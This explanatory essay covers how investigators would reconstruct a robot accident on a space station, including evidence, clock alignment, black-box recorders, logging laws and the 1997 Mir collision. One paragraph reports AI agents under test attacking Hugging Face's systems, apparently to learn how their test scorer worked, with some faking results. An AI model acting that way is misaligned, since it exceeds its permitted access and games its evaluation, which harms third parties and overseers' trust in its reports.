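The organisation leading the investigation may not hold the data. NASA might have the ground operator's commands, while the supplier has the planner's internal logs and the module's owner has the video. Sometimes only the supplier's engineers can interpret those logs, so the investigators depend on a company with an interest in the result. NASA's rule that outside experts can't vote is a partial safeguard. Another option is a joint team. NASA and Boeing formed one after Starliner's first uncrewed test, and it still identified organisational problems in Boeing's work.

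Joint investigations also run into conflicts over secrecy. The U.S. Air Force (2019) warns that agencies have different policies on witnesses, analysis and the release of information. A partner could want to publish what a witness told NASA in confidence. Companies may also want material withheld. NASA coordinated the redactions in its Starliner report with Boeing to protect proprietary and private material (Whitney, *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*). Redacting trade secrets is reasonable, but an agreement should specify who decides when investigators think a company is trying to withhold a paragraph only because it is embarrassing.

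### Robot accidents on Earth

Robert Williams, who died at a Ford casting plant in January 1979, was probably the first person killed by an industrial robot. Winfield and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to get statistics on robot accidents since then. Two newer American studies, Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States* (2023) and *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* by Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), provide some data.

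| Count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety regulator (OSHA), reports containing the word "robot" | 1984 to about 2020 | 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal |
| US occupational health institute (NIOSH) | 1992–2015 | 61 deaths |
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths |
| Sanders and colleagues, severe injury reports to OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries |
| Finnish study of severe accidents | 1989–2006 | 25 accidents, 3 of them fatal |

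Layne covers two more years than the earlier NIOSH count but finds a third fewer deaths, so the total evidently depends on what counts as a robot accident. Even the higher figure is only two or three deaths a year, compared with about 5,000 deaths a year from injuries at work in the United States. One can't estimate an astronaut's risk from any of these numbers without knowing how many hours people spent near robots.

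The circumstances of the accidents are more useful than the totals. In the Finnish study, only about 20% of the accidents happened while the robot was running normally, and many happened while someone was dealing with a fault. On a station, a crew member freeing a stuck free-flyer may therefore be in more danger than one floating past it. Sanders and colleagues found that fixed robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

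At least one country has had a national air accident investigator since 1915. Robots have no equivalent, and Winfield and colleagues note that the family of someone hurt by a household robot would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what happened. This is probably largely because robots usually hurt one worker at a time, in industries that already have their own regulators, whereas a plane crash can kill hundreds of people and alarm everyone who flies. Who investigates a robot accident therefore depends on where the robot was working. The NTSB examined Uber's fatal crash because it happened on a public road. OSHA would normally investigate an accident in an American factory, but it can fine employers, so its inspectors can't offer witnesses the same separation from blame as the NTSB's can.

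A commercial station fits neither arrangement. The NTSB's agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, defines an accident as a launch or re-entry mishap that kills or seriously injures someone. A free-flyer hitting a person in orbit, months after launch, doesn't meet that definition. The man's injury might not count as serious either. The NTSB's list excludes simple finger fractures, although nerve or tendon damage would qualify. Unless the station's contracts name an outside investigator, the companies involved would be left to investigate themselves.

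## How do investigators reconstruct what a machine did?

Investigators reconstruct what a machine did by comparing records of the same events. They align the records to a single clock, look for discrepancies and, where software made the decisions, run it again on the inputs it had at the time. Finding out why the machine acted as it did is harder, especially if it learned its behaviour from data.

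### What each kind of record can prove

After the invented accident, in which the free-flyer crushes a man's hand, investigators would want at least eight kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commands sent and received | What people ordered, when, and whether the order reached the robot | What the sender believed was happening in the module |
| Telemetry (status data the robot radios to the ground) | Speed, battery level and the robot's estimate of its position | Its true position, if the estimate had drifted |
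| Sensor data | What the cameras and other sensors picked up | Whether the software used it |
| The planner's internal state | The goal, the map and the chosen path | Whether the map matched the module |
| Software and model versions | Which program was running | How that program behaves, until someone runs it again |
| Video | Where people and objects were | Anything outside the frame |
| Voice recordings | What people told one another, and when | What they saw but didn't mention |
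| Testimony | What people saw, knew and intended, if they remember it correctly | Exact times, and anything nobody noticed |

Records of software versions can determine what an investigation concludes. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether the equipment case was missing from the robot's own map or only from an older copy on the ground.

One kind of evidence often explains something puzzling in another. Winfield and colleagues illustrate their framework for investigating robot accidents with a fictional care robot that fails to raise the alarm when its owner, Rose, falls in her kitchen. The robot's log contains faulty sensor readings and repeated losses of its connection to the sensors in her flat, but no trace of the fall. The log doesn't show the likely cause of the faulty readings, which emerges when the cleaner mentions in her interview that she wipes the robot all over with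 disinfectant.

Because memory is unreliable, Winfield and colleagues want investigators to corroborate witnesses' accounts of causes with physical evidence where possible. They then use *why-because analysis*, which charts each event and links it to its causes. They check that each cause was necessary, as NASA's investigators do. The chart also includes "unevents", things that should have happened but didn't. In the invented accident, nobody told the ground that the overseer had left. A call that nobody made leaves no entry in the records, so an investigator has to know that the procedure required one to notice that it is missing.

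Voice recordings raise their own problems. The NTSB's *CVR Study* for one aircraft accident examined a mismatch between the identity and the source of a radio transmission, and cross-checked the cockpit recording against the flight data and the controllers' recordings. Voice recordings are also sensitive, and US law strictly limits when the NTSB can release a transcript, according to its *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. A crew that lives within range of the microphones for months would have an even stronger claim to this protection.

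### Three records with three clocks

The voice recorder and the data recorder on an aircraft often have no common clock. *A Linear Programming Model for Time-Alignment* (Tuccio and Townsend, 2012) describes how analysts line them up using events that appear on both. When a pilot presses the microphone key, for example, the data recorder stores the switch position and the voice recorder picks up the transmission. The paper's method first matches the key presses, then fits one time scale to the other.

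Some recorders don't store timestamps. After a Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in 2025, FlightGlobal reported that the helicopter's data recorder had none and that investigators would have to create them manually. The timeline mattered because the altitudes didn't agree. AVweb's *NTSB Delayed In Altitude Verification Of Collision Aircraft* reported that the controller's radar display had shown the helicopter at 200 feet, while the airliner's own equipment put the airliner at about 325 feet.

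In the invented accident, investigators have the ground operator's command log, the robot's log and video from a camera in the module. The times below are also invented.

| Event | Record | Time as recorded | Correction | Time on the ground clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground operator sends "start" | Ground | 14:05:00 | none | 14:05:00 |
| Robot receives "start" | Robot | 14:05:11.5 | −11 s | 14:05:00.5 |
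| Robot begins to move | Robot | 14:05:14 | −11 s | 14:05:03 |
| Overseer leaves the module | Video | 14:04:55 | +14 s | 14:05:09 |
| Bag hits the man's hand | Robot | 14:05:32 | −11 s | 14:05:21 |
| Bag hits the man's hand | Video | 14:05:07 | +14 s | 14:05:21 |
| Ground operator sends "stop" | Ground | 14:05:30 | none | 14:05:30 |
| Robot receives "stop" | Robot | 14:05:41.5 | −11 s | 14:05:30.5 |

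The recorded times can't all be right. Taken literally, they put the injury on the video seven seconds before the robot began to move.

The commands link the robot's clock to the ground's. If a signal takes half a second to reach the station, the robot's clock is ahead by

$$14{:}05{:}11.5 - 14{:}05{:}00 - 0.5\ \text{s} = 11\ \text{s}$$

The "stop" command also gives an offset of 11 seconds, so the robot's clock didn't drift noticeably between the two events. With only one shared event, investigators could find the offset but not the drift. The camera received no commands, so they have to match its clock to the robot's using the impact, which appears as a jolt in the robot's log and is visible on the video. The impact's timestamp in the robot's log is 25 seconds later than its timestamp on the video. Since the robot's clock is 11 seconds fast, the camera's is 14 seconds slow.

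After correction, the logs show the overseer leaving nine seconds after the ground operator sent "start", when the robot had been moving for about six seconds. The uncorrected times put the overseer's departure five seconds before the command, which would mean that the ground operator started a robot nobody was watching. She sent "stop" nine seconds too late, but the uncorrected times put that command two seconds before the impact in the robot's log, which would mean that she reacted in time and the robot failed to respond.

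The corrected times are approximate. If the robot logs its motion every two seconds, the jolt and the first movement could each have happened up to two seconds before the entry that shows it. Given both uncertainties, the overseer left between four and eight seconds after the robot began to move. The robot therefore moved first, but if she had left only one second afterwards, investigators couldn't have determined the order from these records and would have had to say so in their report. The records also don't prove that she knew the robot was moving, since she may have had her back to it.

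### The ethical black box

Investigators would have an easier job if every robot carried something like a flight recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft standard for one in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

The recorder can be a program running alongside the robot's control software, a separate program connected over a network, or a physical unit attached to the robot. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't change what the robot does. When its memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest entries.

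The recorder can store the commands sent to the motors and what the motors did, along with sensor readings, pictures, sound, battery level, users' commands and the robot's replies. It can also store a code for each decision the robot makes, with a reason. Every entry carries both the recorder's time and the robot's own time in case the two clocks differ. One entry must name a person responsible for the robot and give their contact details.

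The draft suggests logging motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, pictures every ten seconds, and commands as they arrive. These intervals are long for a free-flying robot, which at 0.3 metres per second moves 60 centimetres between motor readings and three metres between pictures. The robot's 18-second trip in the hypothetical accident would produce about nine sets of motor readings and one or two pictures, which might not show the hand.

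What the draft leaves out matters more to a station:

- There is no standard field for the robot's position, although the earlier framework by Winfield and colleagues included it. Astrobee's position estimates drifted during the planning test, so this would be among the first things to check.
- There is no field for the version of the map or the learned model. Even the robot's own version number is optional.
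- Nearly all the operating data is optional, including the motors, the sensors and the reason for a decision. A recorder that stored little more than the time could satisfy the draft's list of required fields.

Robots have different parts, so some flexibility in what they record makes sense, and manufacturers can add their own fields. Aviation is much stricter. New aircraft must monitor at least 88 parameters, according to the NTSB, and some recorders store more than 1,000.

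Each entry also carries a checksum, a short code that reveals accidental damage to the data. Someone able to edit an entry could also calculate a new checksum, because it isn't cryptographic, so a tamper-evident record would need something stronger. Investigators should also check logs for mistakes. One entry in the draft's sample log is timestamped about 11 seconds earlier than the entry before it, apparently because somebody copied the time from an earlier line.

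### Staged accidents

The British research project RoboTIPS tests the recorder by staging accidents for people to investigate. It planned to use real robots in settings such as assisted living and education, with volunteers acting as victims, witnesses and investigators.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident and investigation staged in Bristol in February 2024. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears, in this case to help with lifting. Student volunteers played a warehouse worker called Paul, his colleague Mike, a second supervisor, a manager and a paramedic, and one of the researchers played the manufacturer's expert. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole story beforehand. Two investigators arrived after the accident, knowing only what type of robot it involved.

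In the story, Paul and Mike have a scuffle and Mike falls. Paul then goes back to lifting boxes without a supervisor, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. The investigators inspect the scene, interview everyone and then read the log, which holds 12 readings a second. The log should have included signals from Paul's arm muscles, but a fault that day stopped the recorder from capturing them.

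| Question | Accounts in the scenario | Log | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike says yes, deliberately. Paul says no. | No movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle | Low |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul says the exoskeleton stopped responding. His manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement. | Every reading fell to zero | High |

The log supported Paul both times, but less strongly for the scuffle. There, the investigators lacked the muscle data. The recorder also covered only the exoskeleton's elbows, so it might have missed a shove with the shoulder. For the falling box, the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it on purpose.

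Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss but later concede that they could also come from a fault in the recorder. They recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot was powered up and working. Paul's account helped to settle the matter, but in an accident that left no witness able to speak, the zeros alone would have been weaker evidence than they appeared.

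The investigators had trouble reading the data and had no exoskeleton expert on the team. They wanted software that could plot the readings or play them back. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, though they warned that a log can be persuasive but incomplete. A sensible compromise is to take a short, open account from each witness immediately, read the log, and then interview the witnesses again about specific moments. The early account is particularly valuable on a station, where the witnesses go on living together.

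Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had also helped write the project's framework, so the exercise wasn't a fully independent test. It shows that a simple log can settle a dispute between witnesses, but one exercise isn't enough to tell how often that would happen.

### When the controller learned its behaviour

With conventional software, an engineer can usually follow the log through the code and find the rule that produced an action. A learned controller has no such rule, because it turns inputs into outputs using a great many numbers set by training. Its log shows only the inputs and outputs. In the variant of the invented accident where the free-flyer has learned to swing a loaded bag wide around corners, an engineer would find no number that stands for "turn wide when the bag is heavy".

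Investigators can still experiment on the controller. They need an exact copy of it as it was at the moment of the accident, which is a problem if it learns on the job, because the copy that the supplier tested before launch is out of date and the one aboard may have changed again since. They then feed the copy the logged inputs and check that it produces the logged actions:

$$f_{\theta}(x_t) = a_t \quad \text{for every step } t$$

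Here $f_{\theta}$ is the controller with its learned numbers $\theta$, $x_t$ is everything it received at step $t$, and $a_t$ is what it did. If the two sides differ, the copy or the log is missing something. For example, the controller may make some choices at random or use an input that nobody recorded. A log that is detailed enough for a timeline may also be too sparse for a replay, since readings two seconds apart can't properly reproduce the behavior of a controller that acts ten times a second.

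Once the replay matches, investigators can change one input at a time. If the robot turns tightly with an empty bag and wide with a full one, the load caused the wider turn. If adding a clear image of a hand changes nothing, the controller wasn't responding to people in its path. The Astrobee planning test made this kind of comparison by flying each trajectory from both a cold and a warm start.

These counterfactual tests have limits:

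- As soon as the robot acts differently, it would have been somewhere else and its cameras would have seen something else. The logged inputs no longer apply, and the rest of the test depends on how good the simulator is.
- Two inputs may each be enough to cause the wide turn. Removing either one changes nothing, and both then look innocent.
- People choose which inputs to change, and may never think of the one that mattered.

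Winfield and colleagues suggest that a recorder could help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", although they admit that the robot would then have to read its own black box, which breaks the rule that data flows only one way. In their sample entry, a wheeled robot turns left and gives the reason "obstacle detected". An investigator can check this reason against the infrared readings in the same entry, where two of the eight are higher than the rest.

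A robot's stated reason for an action is good evidence if a fixed rule in its software generated it. A reason generated by a language model is itself the output of a learned system, and may be plausible but have little to do with the action. Investigators should treat it much as they treat testimony, as a lead to test. If the stated reason for a wide turn was to avoid a cable, they can remove the cable from the inputs and see whether the robot still turns wide.

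Such reasoning gets harder to read as the amount grows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. METR had no exact times for individual actions, so it reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked, apparently only as small tests. There was too much material for people to read, so METR used other AI agents for most of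 the analysis. These agents ran on one of the models involved in the attack, and they made errors that METR sometimes didn't notice for a while. They classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak as interested in the program that would score their test, and about 60% as mainly motivated by that interest. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by finding out how the scorer worked, but it hadn't had time to check the classifications carefully and was much less sure of the agents' motives than of their actions.

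### Legal duties to keep records

Two European laws will require some of these records. One is the EU's AI Act, whose Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logging duty, like the Act's duties on human oversight, starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act doesn't set a sampling rate or list the readings a robot must store. After a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. This rule would help preserve the model for a replay.

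From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make it possible to keep a log of interventions in a machine and of safety software uploaded to it after sale, for five years after each upload. If a machine's control system keeps learning, the machine must also record data on safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year. These logs are only for showing national authorities, on request, that the machine meets the rules, so an injured worker couldn't demand them under the Regulation.

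Six months is also a short time to keep records for a station, because a robot may wait longer than that for a flight home, and engineers may find its faults only after opening it up. It isn't clear that either law applies to a robot in orbit, and the Machinery Regulation excludes even mobile offshore units and the machinery on board. A station operator that wants these records will have to ask for them in its contracts.

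### Missing, overwritten and proprietary data

A recorder can fail without anyone noticing until its data is needed. In a presentation on an accident investigation, the NTSB (2016) listed earlier cases in which voice recorders or microphones hadn't worked, the sound was poor or the tape hadn't erased properly before recording again. An inspector had checked the accident aircraft four months earlier but couldn't test its voice recorder because the aircraft had no power. Federal guidance recommends testing the recorder before the first flight of each day. A station could likewise test a robot's recorder before its first trip of the day, which would take almost no crew time if the ground ran the test.

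Other equipment sometimes holds data that the recorder lacks. When a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand in 1991, fire destroyed the tape in its data recorder. Investigators took memory chips from the damaged engine controllers, mounted them on a laboratory unit and recovered fault messages about the thrust reverser that had opened in flight. After an accident with a free-flyer, its dock and the station's network equipment might hold useful data that nobody meant as evidence.

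Overwriting is easier to prevent. Winfield and colleagues note that a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. A robot's recorder need not be so limited. Pictures take up most of the space in the draft standard's sample log, at about 300 kilobytes each. Saving a picture every ten seconds would take 2.7 gigabytes a day, or roughly twice that in the text format the draft prescribes, so a 64-gigabyte memory card would hold about 12 days of data. The greater danger is that somebody puts the robot back to work before anyone has copied the log. Someone should copy it before the robot's next trip and before any software update.

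Even when data survives, investigators may be unable to read it. A recorder stores raw numbers, and investigators need the right documents to convert them into speeds and positions. The *FDR Read-out Study* (2005) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found that aircraft operators often had incomplete or outdated documents, or none at all, which sometimes delayed the work significantly. If a robot's supplier has gone out of business, there may be nobody left who can explain the robot's log.

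A supplier that is still in business may not want to explain what its machine did. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report and withheld some details as intellectual property. METR said nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. That arrangement depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, which is a long time to rely on a company's goodwill. A station operator has more leverage before launch than after an injury. It could refuse to fly a robot until the supplier has given an independent party the documents needed to read the robot's logs and a copy of every software version and learned model the supplier installs.

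## Why was the crew blamed for the 1997 collision with Mir?

Russian officials blamed the crew because the commander was steering the cargo ship when it hit Mir, and because they had found no broken equipment. Two years later, a joint American and Russian commission rejected that explanation as too simple. The commander made mistakes, but he was exhausted, and mission control had asked him to judge the speed of a seven-tonne spacecraft from a television picture, with the radar that could have measured it switched off.

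### Why a person was steering

Progress freighters normally docked with Mir automatically, using a Ukrainian radar system called Kurs. Each freighter needed its own set, which was destroyed when the freighter burned up in the atmosphere at the end of its mission. After the Soviet Union broke up, the makers raised the price by 400%, according to *All Heaven in a Rage* (Burrough, 1998), and Russia could no longer afford it.

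The alternative to Kurs was TORU, a remote control system the Russians had developed as a backup. A cosmonaut aboard Mir steered the freighter with two hand controllers while watching video from a camera on the freighter. Stephen Ellis's human-factors account, *Collision in Space*, says that cosmonauts had previously taken over only within 200 metres of the station. The flight rules required them to abandon a docking if Kurs failed more than a kilometre out. Replacing Kurs with TORU would require them to take over from several kilometres away.

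Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, first tried this on 4 March 1997, from 8 kilometres. No picture appeared on his monitor, so he broke off the approach and steered the freighter clear using what the crew could see through the windows. The crew's guesses of how close it came ranged from 30 to 200 metres.

Engineers suspected that the Kurs radar, which was still partly on, had interfered with the picture, so they decided to switch it off completely for the second attempt. This fix caused another failure, because the commander lost his readings of distance and speed and had to use a handheld laser rangefinder and a stopwatch instead. NASA's *Spektr of Failure*, a safety case study, advises engineers to analyse the new ways a new system can fail and to prepare backup plans.

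Some people at mission control openly doubted that Tsibliyev was fit for the test. Viktor Blagov, the deputy flight director, referred the question to the doctors, who approved the test. He later told Burrough that there had been "pressure on them to approve this". NASA took little notice, partly because cosmonauts had often used TORU close to the station and the name "TORU test" did not indicate that this test was different. Nobody on the ground briefed Michael Foale, the American aboard, about the test or told him about the near miss in March.

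By his own count, Tsibliyev had had two days off in four months. He had spent much of June looking for coolant leaks, then took part in a 12-night sleep experiment whose instruments kept him awake. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General's Letter to Congress Concerning the Shuttle-Mir Program* (1997) notes that he argued repeatedly with ground control that month and believed that controllers weren't taking his concerns seriously. When he complained on 20 June, mission control had a general tell him that he was there to work. On the eve of the test, Tsibliyev told the flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, that it was dangerous.

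### Sixteen minutes

On 25 June, an engine burn sent the freighter, Progress M-34, back towards Mir, and Tsibliyev took control. Accounts of the distances differ. Burrough says the plan was to dock from five miles (8 kilometres), the distance of the March test. The figures in *Collision in Space* are probably the best available, because Ellis drew on NASA's analysis and conversations with NASA staff in Houston.

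| Point in the approach | Distance from Mir | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Commander takes control | 6 km | 6.5 m/s (planned: 5.0 m/s) |
| Commander begins continuous braking | About 250 m | Roughly 5–7 m/s (estimate) |
| Impact | 0 | About 3 m/s |

The freighter was already 30% too fast when Tsibliyev took over. The commission later attributed this to weak thrust from the engines used for braking, so he did not cause the excess speed at the start.

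His job was to keep Mir in the centre of the screen and time his braking by how many squares of a grid its image covered. This is a poor way to measure speed. The size $s$ of the image is inversely proportional to the distance $r$, so at a closing speed $v$ it grows each second by the fraction

$$\frac{1}{s}\frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{v}{r}$$

At 6 kilometres, the image of Mir grew by about 0.11% a second. At the planned speed it would have grown by 0.08% a second, and hardly anyone could see that difference on a blurry monitor. At 250 metres it was growing by 2% or 3% a second, which is much easier to notice, but there was very little time left.

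The crew also had a poor view. The freighter came from above, so its camera looked down on Mir against moving clouds, and Tsibliyev said the station and the clouds looked very similar. Foale and Lazutkin watched from the windows with laser rangefinders, but they couldn't see the freighter when Tsibliyev needed a reading.

When Lazutkin finally saw the freighter, he told Foale to get into the escape craft. Tsibliyev was braking continuously and pushing the freighter downwards to clear the station. According to NASA's *Collision and Recovery*, it struck a solar array on the Spektr science module, then hit the module itself, buckling a radiator and breaching the hull.

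The crew had about 28 minutes before the falling pressure would have forced them to leave. Lazutkin had seen where the freighter hit, so they knew which module to seal. He and Foale cut or disconnected the cables running through Spektr's hatch and closed it about 11 minutes after the impact. They saved the station, but it lost 35% of its generating capacity.

### The evidence

On 12 September, Valery Ryumin, the Russian coordinator of the joint programme, described the evidence to NASA in a statement published by the website NASA Watch. He was speaking for Energia, the company that owned Mir and oversaw its daily operation. Energia had used:

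- telemetry from both Mir and the freighter
- video of the approach
- the crew's reports to the ground
- what the crew members said to one another during the approach
- tests on the freighter after the collision, to establish its mass and how that mass was distributed.

The conversations were particularly valuable because the crew was out of radio contact with mission control when the freighter hit. The tests of the freighter's mass addressed a popular theory, which sources at mission control had given to reporters, that Tsibliyev forgot to allow for more than a ton of rubbish aboard. Ellis reports that the rubbish did shift the centre of mass, but that NASA's analysis found it well within acceptable limits and ruled it out as a factor. The final commission did find that tilting the freighter made it speed up, because of where its thrusters sat relative to its centre of gravity. This was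 a property of the spacecraft, and a pilot who kept tilting it to hold Mir in view could make it go faster without realising.

Telemetry also can't show why a hand controller moved. The Independent recounts a story from Burrough's book about the accident, in which Foale accidentally knocked Tsibliyev's arm with his foot just before impact. Lazutkin said this turned the freighter so that it hit Mir with its side, and the newspaper's account suggests the bump may have saved the crew's lives. If the story is true, someone reading only the telemetry would have mistaken the bump for a deliberate steering command.

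### How the official account changed

Politicians and managers gave their opinions before any inquiry had reported. In early August, President Boris Yeltsin said that "a human factor, not equipment" appeared to be responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Bumpy Landing May Be Sign for Mir Crew* reports that on 14 August, before the two cosmonauts had taken off their spacesuits after landing, Blagov announced that there had been "not one single fault" in the systems of Mir or the freighter. He concluded that technology wasn't to blame. But equipment can work exactly as designed and still be unfit for the job. The later finding about weak engine thrust also casts doubt on his premise.

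The same report quotes Yeltsin's aeronautics adviser as saying that Russia had given up looking for scapegoats.

Tsibliyev's defence was only partly convincing. The Houston Chronicle's *Mir Commander Defends Actions, Cites Data Failure* reports that on 30 July, while still in orbit, he said that instrument failure had played a role and that his steering had kept the accident from becoming fatal. Back on Earth, he blamed a lack of money. *Mir cosmonauts hit back at their critics* (Womack, 1997) reports that he also said he had used manual control only because his monitors for automatic docking weren't working properly. This last claim is hard to believe, because mission control had planned the manual test in advance and switched the radar off on purpose. He did lack essential data, but because of mission control's plan rather than a breakdown.

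In early September, a special inquiry commission formed only two weeks earlier found both cosmonauts culpable "beyond any doubt", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Beleaguered Mir Crewmen May Be Fined in Accident*. Ryumin said he felt sorry for them but would probably have to fine them.

Ryumin's statement to NASA on 12 September was milder. Energia still thought crew errors were the main cause, but it now attributed them specifically to the commander, saying he had not followed the written procedures. Ryumin also admitted mistakes on the ground. Energia had been too encouraged by the commander's simulator results, and it had accepted the cosmonaut training centre's suggestion that the flight engineer be left out of the operation. It had also relied on the past success of similar procedures, even though there had been a near miss about three months before the crash. Ryumin added that a separate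 committee under Vladimir Utkin, a senior Russian space engineer, had not finished its review.

Energia was judging a test in which it had a large stake. Blaming the commander would suggest that the ageing station was still usable, and NASA was about to decide whether to send another astronaut there. Before the landing, the newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets* had predicted that officials would prefer to blame the "human factor" for similar reasons. The motive is plausible, but nothing in Ryumin's statement proves it. Members of the US Congress were also suspicious. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight, Part I* (House Committee on Science, 1997) records a hearing on 18 September at which the chairman urged Russia to face its shortage of money instead of scapegoating the cosmonauts by fining and disgracing them.

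The following day, Utkin and Thomas Stafford, a former astronaut who led NASA's outside review team, signed a joint statement. It said that crews should not attempt this kind of long-range remote docking in normal operations without data on distance and speed. About a week later, the head of a Russian commission said that its report blamed neither Tsibliyev nor mission control. The Irish Times' *Overwork led to `Mir' problems, report says* lists overwork and insufficient training as the key factors.

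The two men's full conclusions appeared in August 1999, in the Stafford Task Force–Utkin Advisory Expert Council Joint Commission's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* (1999). It criticised earlier reports because they "tended to affix blame on one particular individual or organization". It found no sole or root cause and instead listed about a dozen contributing events, including:

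- inadequate planning and safety review of the test
- simulator training without a realistic background of moving clouds and ground
- no information about the freighter's orientation relative to Mir
- too little propellant for a second attempt
- possible fatigue and stress.

This is much better than the September verdict, but the list isn't ranked and doesn't say who approved the test. An inadequate safety review looks very much like a root cause in NASA's sense. The commission also wasn't fully detached from the programme. NASA's inspector general told the 1997 hearing that some current and former employees doubted the independence of Stafford's team.

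The outcome of the threatened fines is unclear. The Independent's headline, *Mir astronauts are fined for their prang in space*, presents them as settled, but in the article Ryumin says only that they are likely. Another cosmonaut, Gennady Strekalov, had already been penalised after his 1995 flight. Cosmonauts earned bonuses of up to $1,000 for difficult manoeuvres such as dockings, which gave managers an easy way to punish them. Ellis suggests that the same pay system may have contributed to the accident by pressuring crews to finish difficult tasks even when something seemed wrong. Tsibliyev had already failed to complete the March docking.

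### Was the commander at fault?

Energia accused Tsibliyev of braking too late, failing to cancel the freighter's sideways movement, and continuing the approach at 400 metres when the craft was already moving too fast.

**Late braking.** He certainly braked too late to stop. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose he braked steadily for $T$ seconds over the last 250 metres and hit Mir at 3 metres per second. His speed $v$ when he began, his deceleration $a$ and the distance he needed to stop are then

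$$v = \frac{500}{T} - 3, \qquad a = \frac{v - 3}{T}, \qquad d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Ellis puts $T$ at about a minute. If $T$ is 60 seconds, the speed is 5.3 metres per second and the stopping distance is about 365 metres. If it is 50 seconds, the speed is 7 metres per second and the stopping distance is about 305 metres. Braking from 250 metres was therefore too late, but full braking from 400 metres would probably have been just enough.

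This supports Energia's view that he should have braked earlier, but his error was mostly excusable. He may not have been able to tell that he needed to brake sooner, because he couldn't read his speed from an instrument and the picture gave little warning until late in the approach. Mission control had also told him to save fuel for a later inspection flight around Mir, which gave him a reason to brake sparingly.

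The criticism of Tsibliyev over the freighter's sideways movement is weak. The camera had a narrow view, so he had to keep turning the freighter to hold Mir on the screen. On a monitor, turning looks very much like drifting sideways, and without a display of the freighter's relative orientation, he could not reliably tell the two apart.

The most serious charge is that the commander carried on with the docking at 400 metres. The record of thruster firings doesn't suggest that he tried to break it off. He could have done so, since he had broken off the approach in March. At the estimated speeds, the freighter took between 20 and 30 seconds to go from 400 metres to 250, where Ellis thinks the commander first realised how fast it was going. Energia had analysed the telemetry by the time it described the speed at 400 metres, so its statement doesn't establish that he knew the speed during the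 approach.

Tsibliyev could be criticised for not breaking off long before 400 metres, but that criticism applies at least as much to the people who planned the test. Breaking off that early is a reasonable rule for a pilot who can't tell how fast he is approaching. However, Tsibliyev was in that position from the moment he took control, so he could hardly have flown the test at all if he had applied the rule strictly.

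Ellis adds a fourth error, the choice of final avoidance manoeuvre. In simulations after the crash, many other manoeuvres would have avoided a collision, and so would doing nothing. Tsibliyev had about a minute to choose and no simulator to test the alternatives, so it would be unfair to blame him for this error.

The evidence that Tsibliyev was simply a bad pilot is mixed. He had gently bumped a Soyuz spacecraft into Mir in 1994, but he also had a reputation as one of the best TORU operators. After the crash, other cosmonauts tried a similar approach in the simulator, and some of them missed the docking port or hit the station. The only one who braked successfully did so partly because he ignored the instructions, according to Andrey Malikov, whom Ellis quotes from a television documentary. This is hard to reconcile with Energia's criticism of Tsibliyev for not following procedures. However,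 many of these simulations used a badly unbalanced freighter, which was probably harder to fly than the real one.

His training was also out of date. Ellis says Tsibliyev last used the simulator four months before the accident, while the Joint Commission says the crew had gone five and a half months without a docking simulation. The longer figure is more likely, because the crew went up in February and had no simulator aboard, so the gap must have been more than four months.

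The case against Lazutkin is even weaker. The published accounts of the "beyond any doubt" finding don't identify anything he did wrong. Energia had agreed to leave him out of the operation, and he spent part of the approach looking for the freighter through the windows.

Tsibliyev thought the test was dangerous and could, in principle, have refused it. He would deserve some blame if refusing had been easy, but five days earlier a general had reprimanded him for complaining about a sleep experiment, and he could have lost a bonus and perhaps another flight if he refused. The doctors and managers could have cancelled the test at much less personal risk.

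### When a person replaces an automatic system

Switching off Kurs gave Tsibliyev more to do than steer:

| Task | Normal docking with Kurs | Test on 25 June |
|---|---|---|
| Measure distance and speed | Radar | The commander, from a grid on a screen |
| Steer and brake | Automatic system | The commander |
| Watch for trouble | Cosmonauts | Two crew members at windows, who saw the freighter too late |

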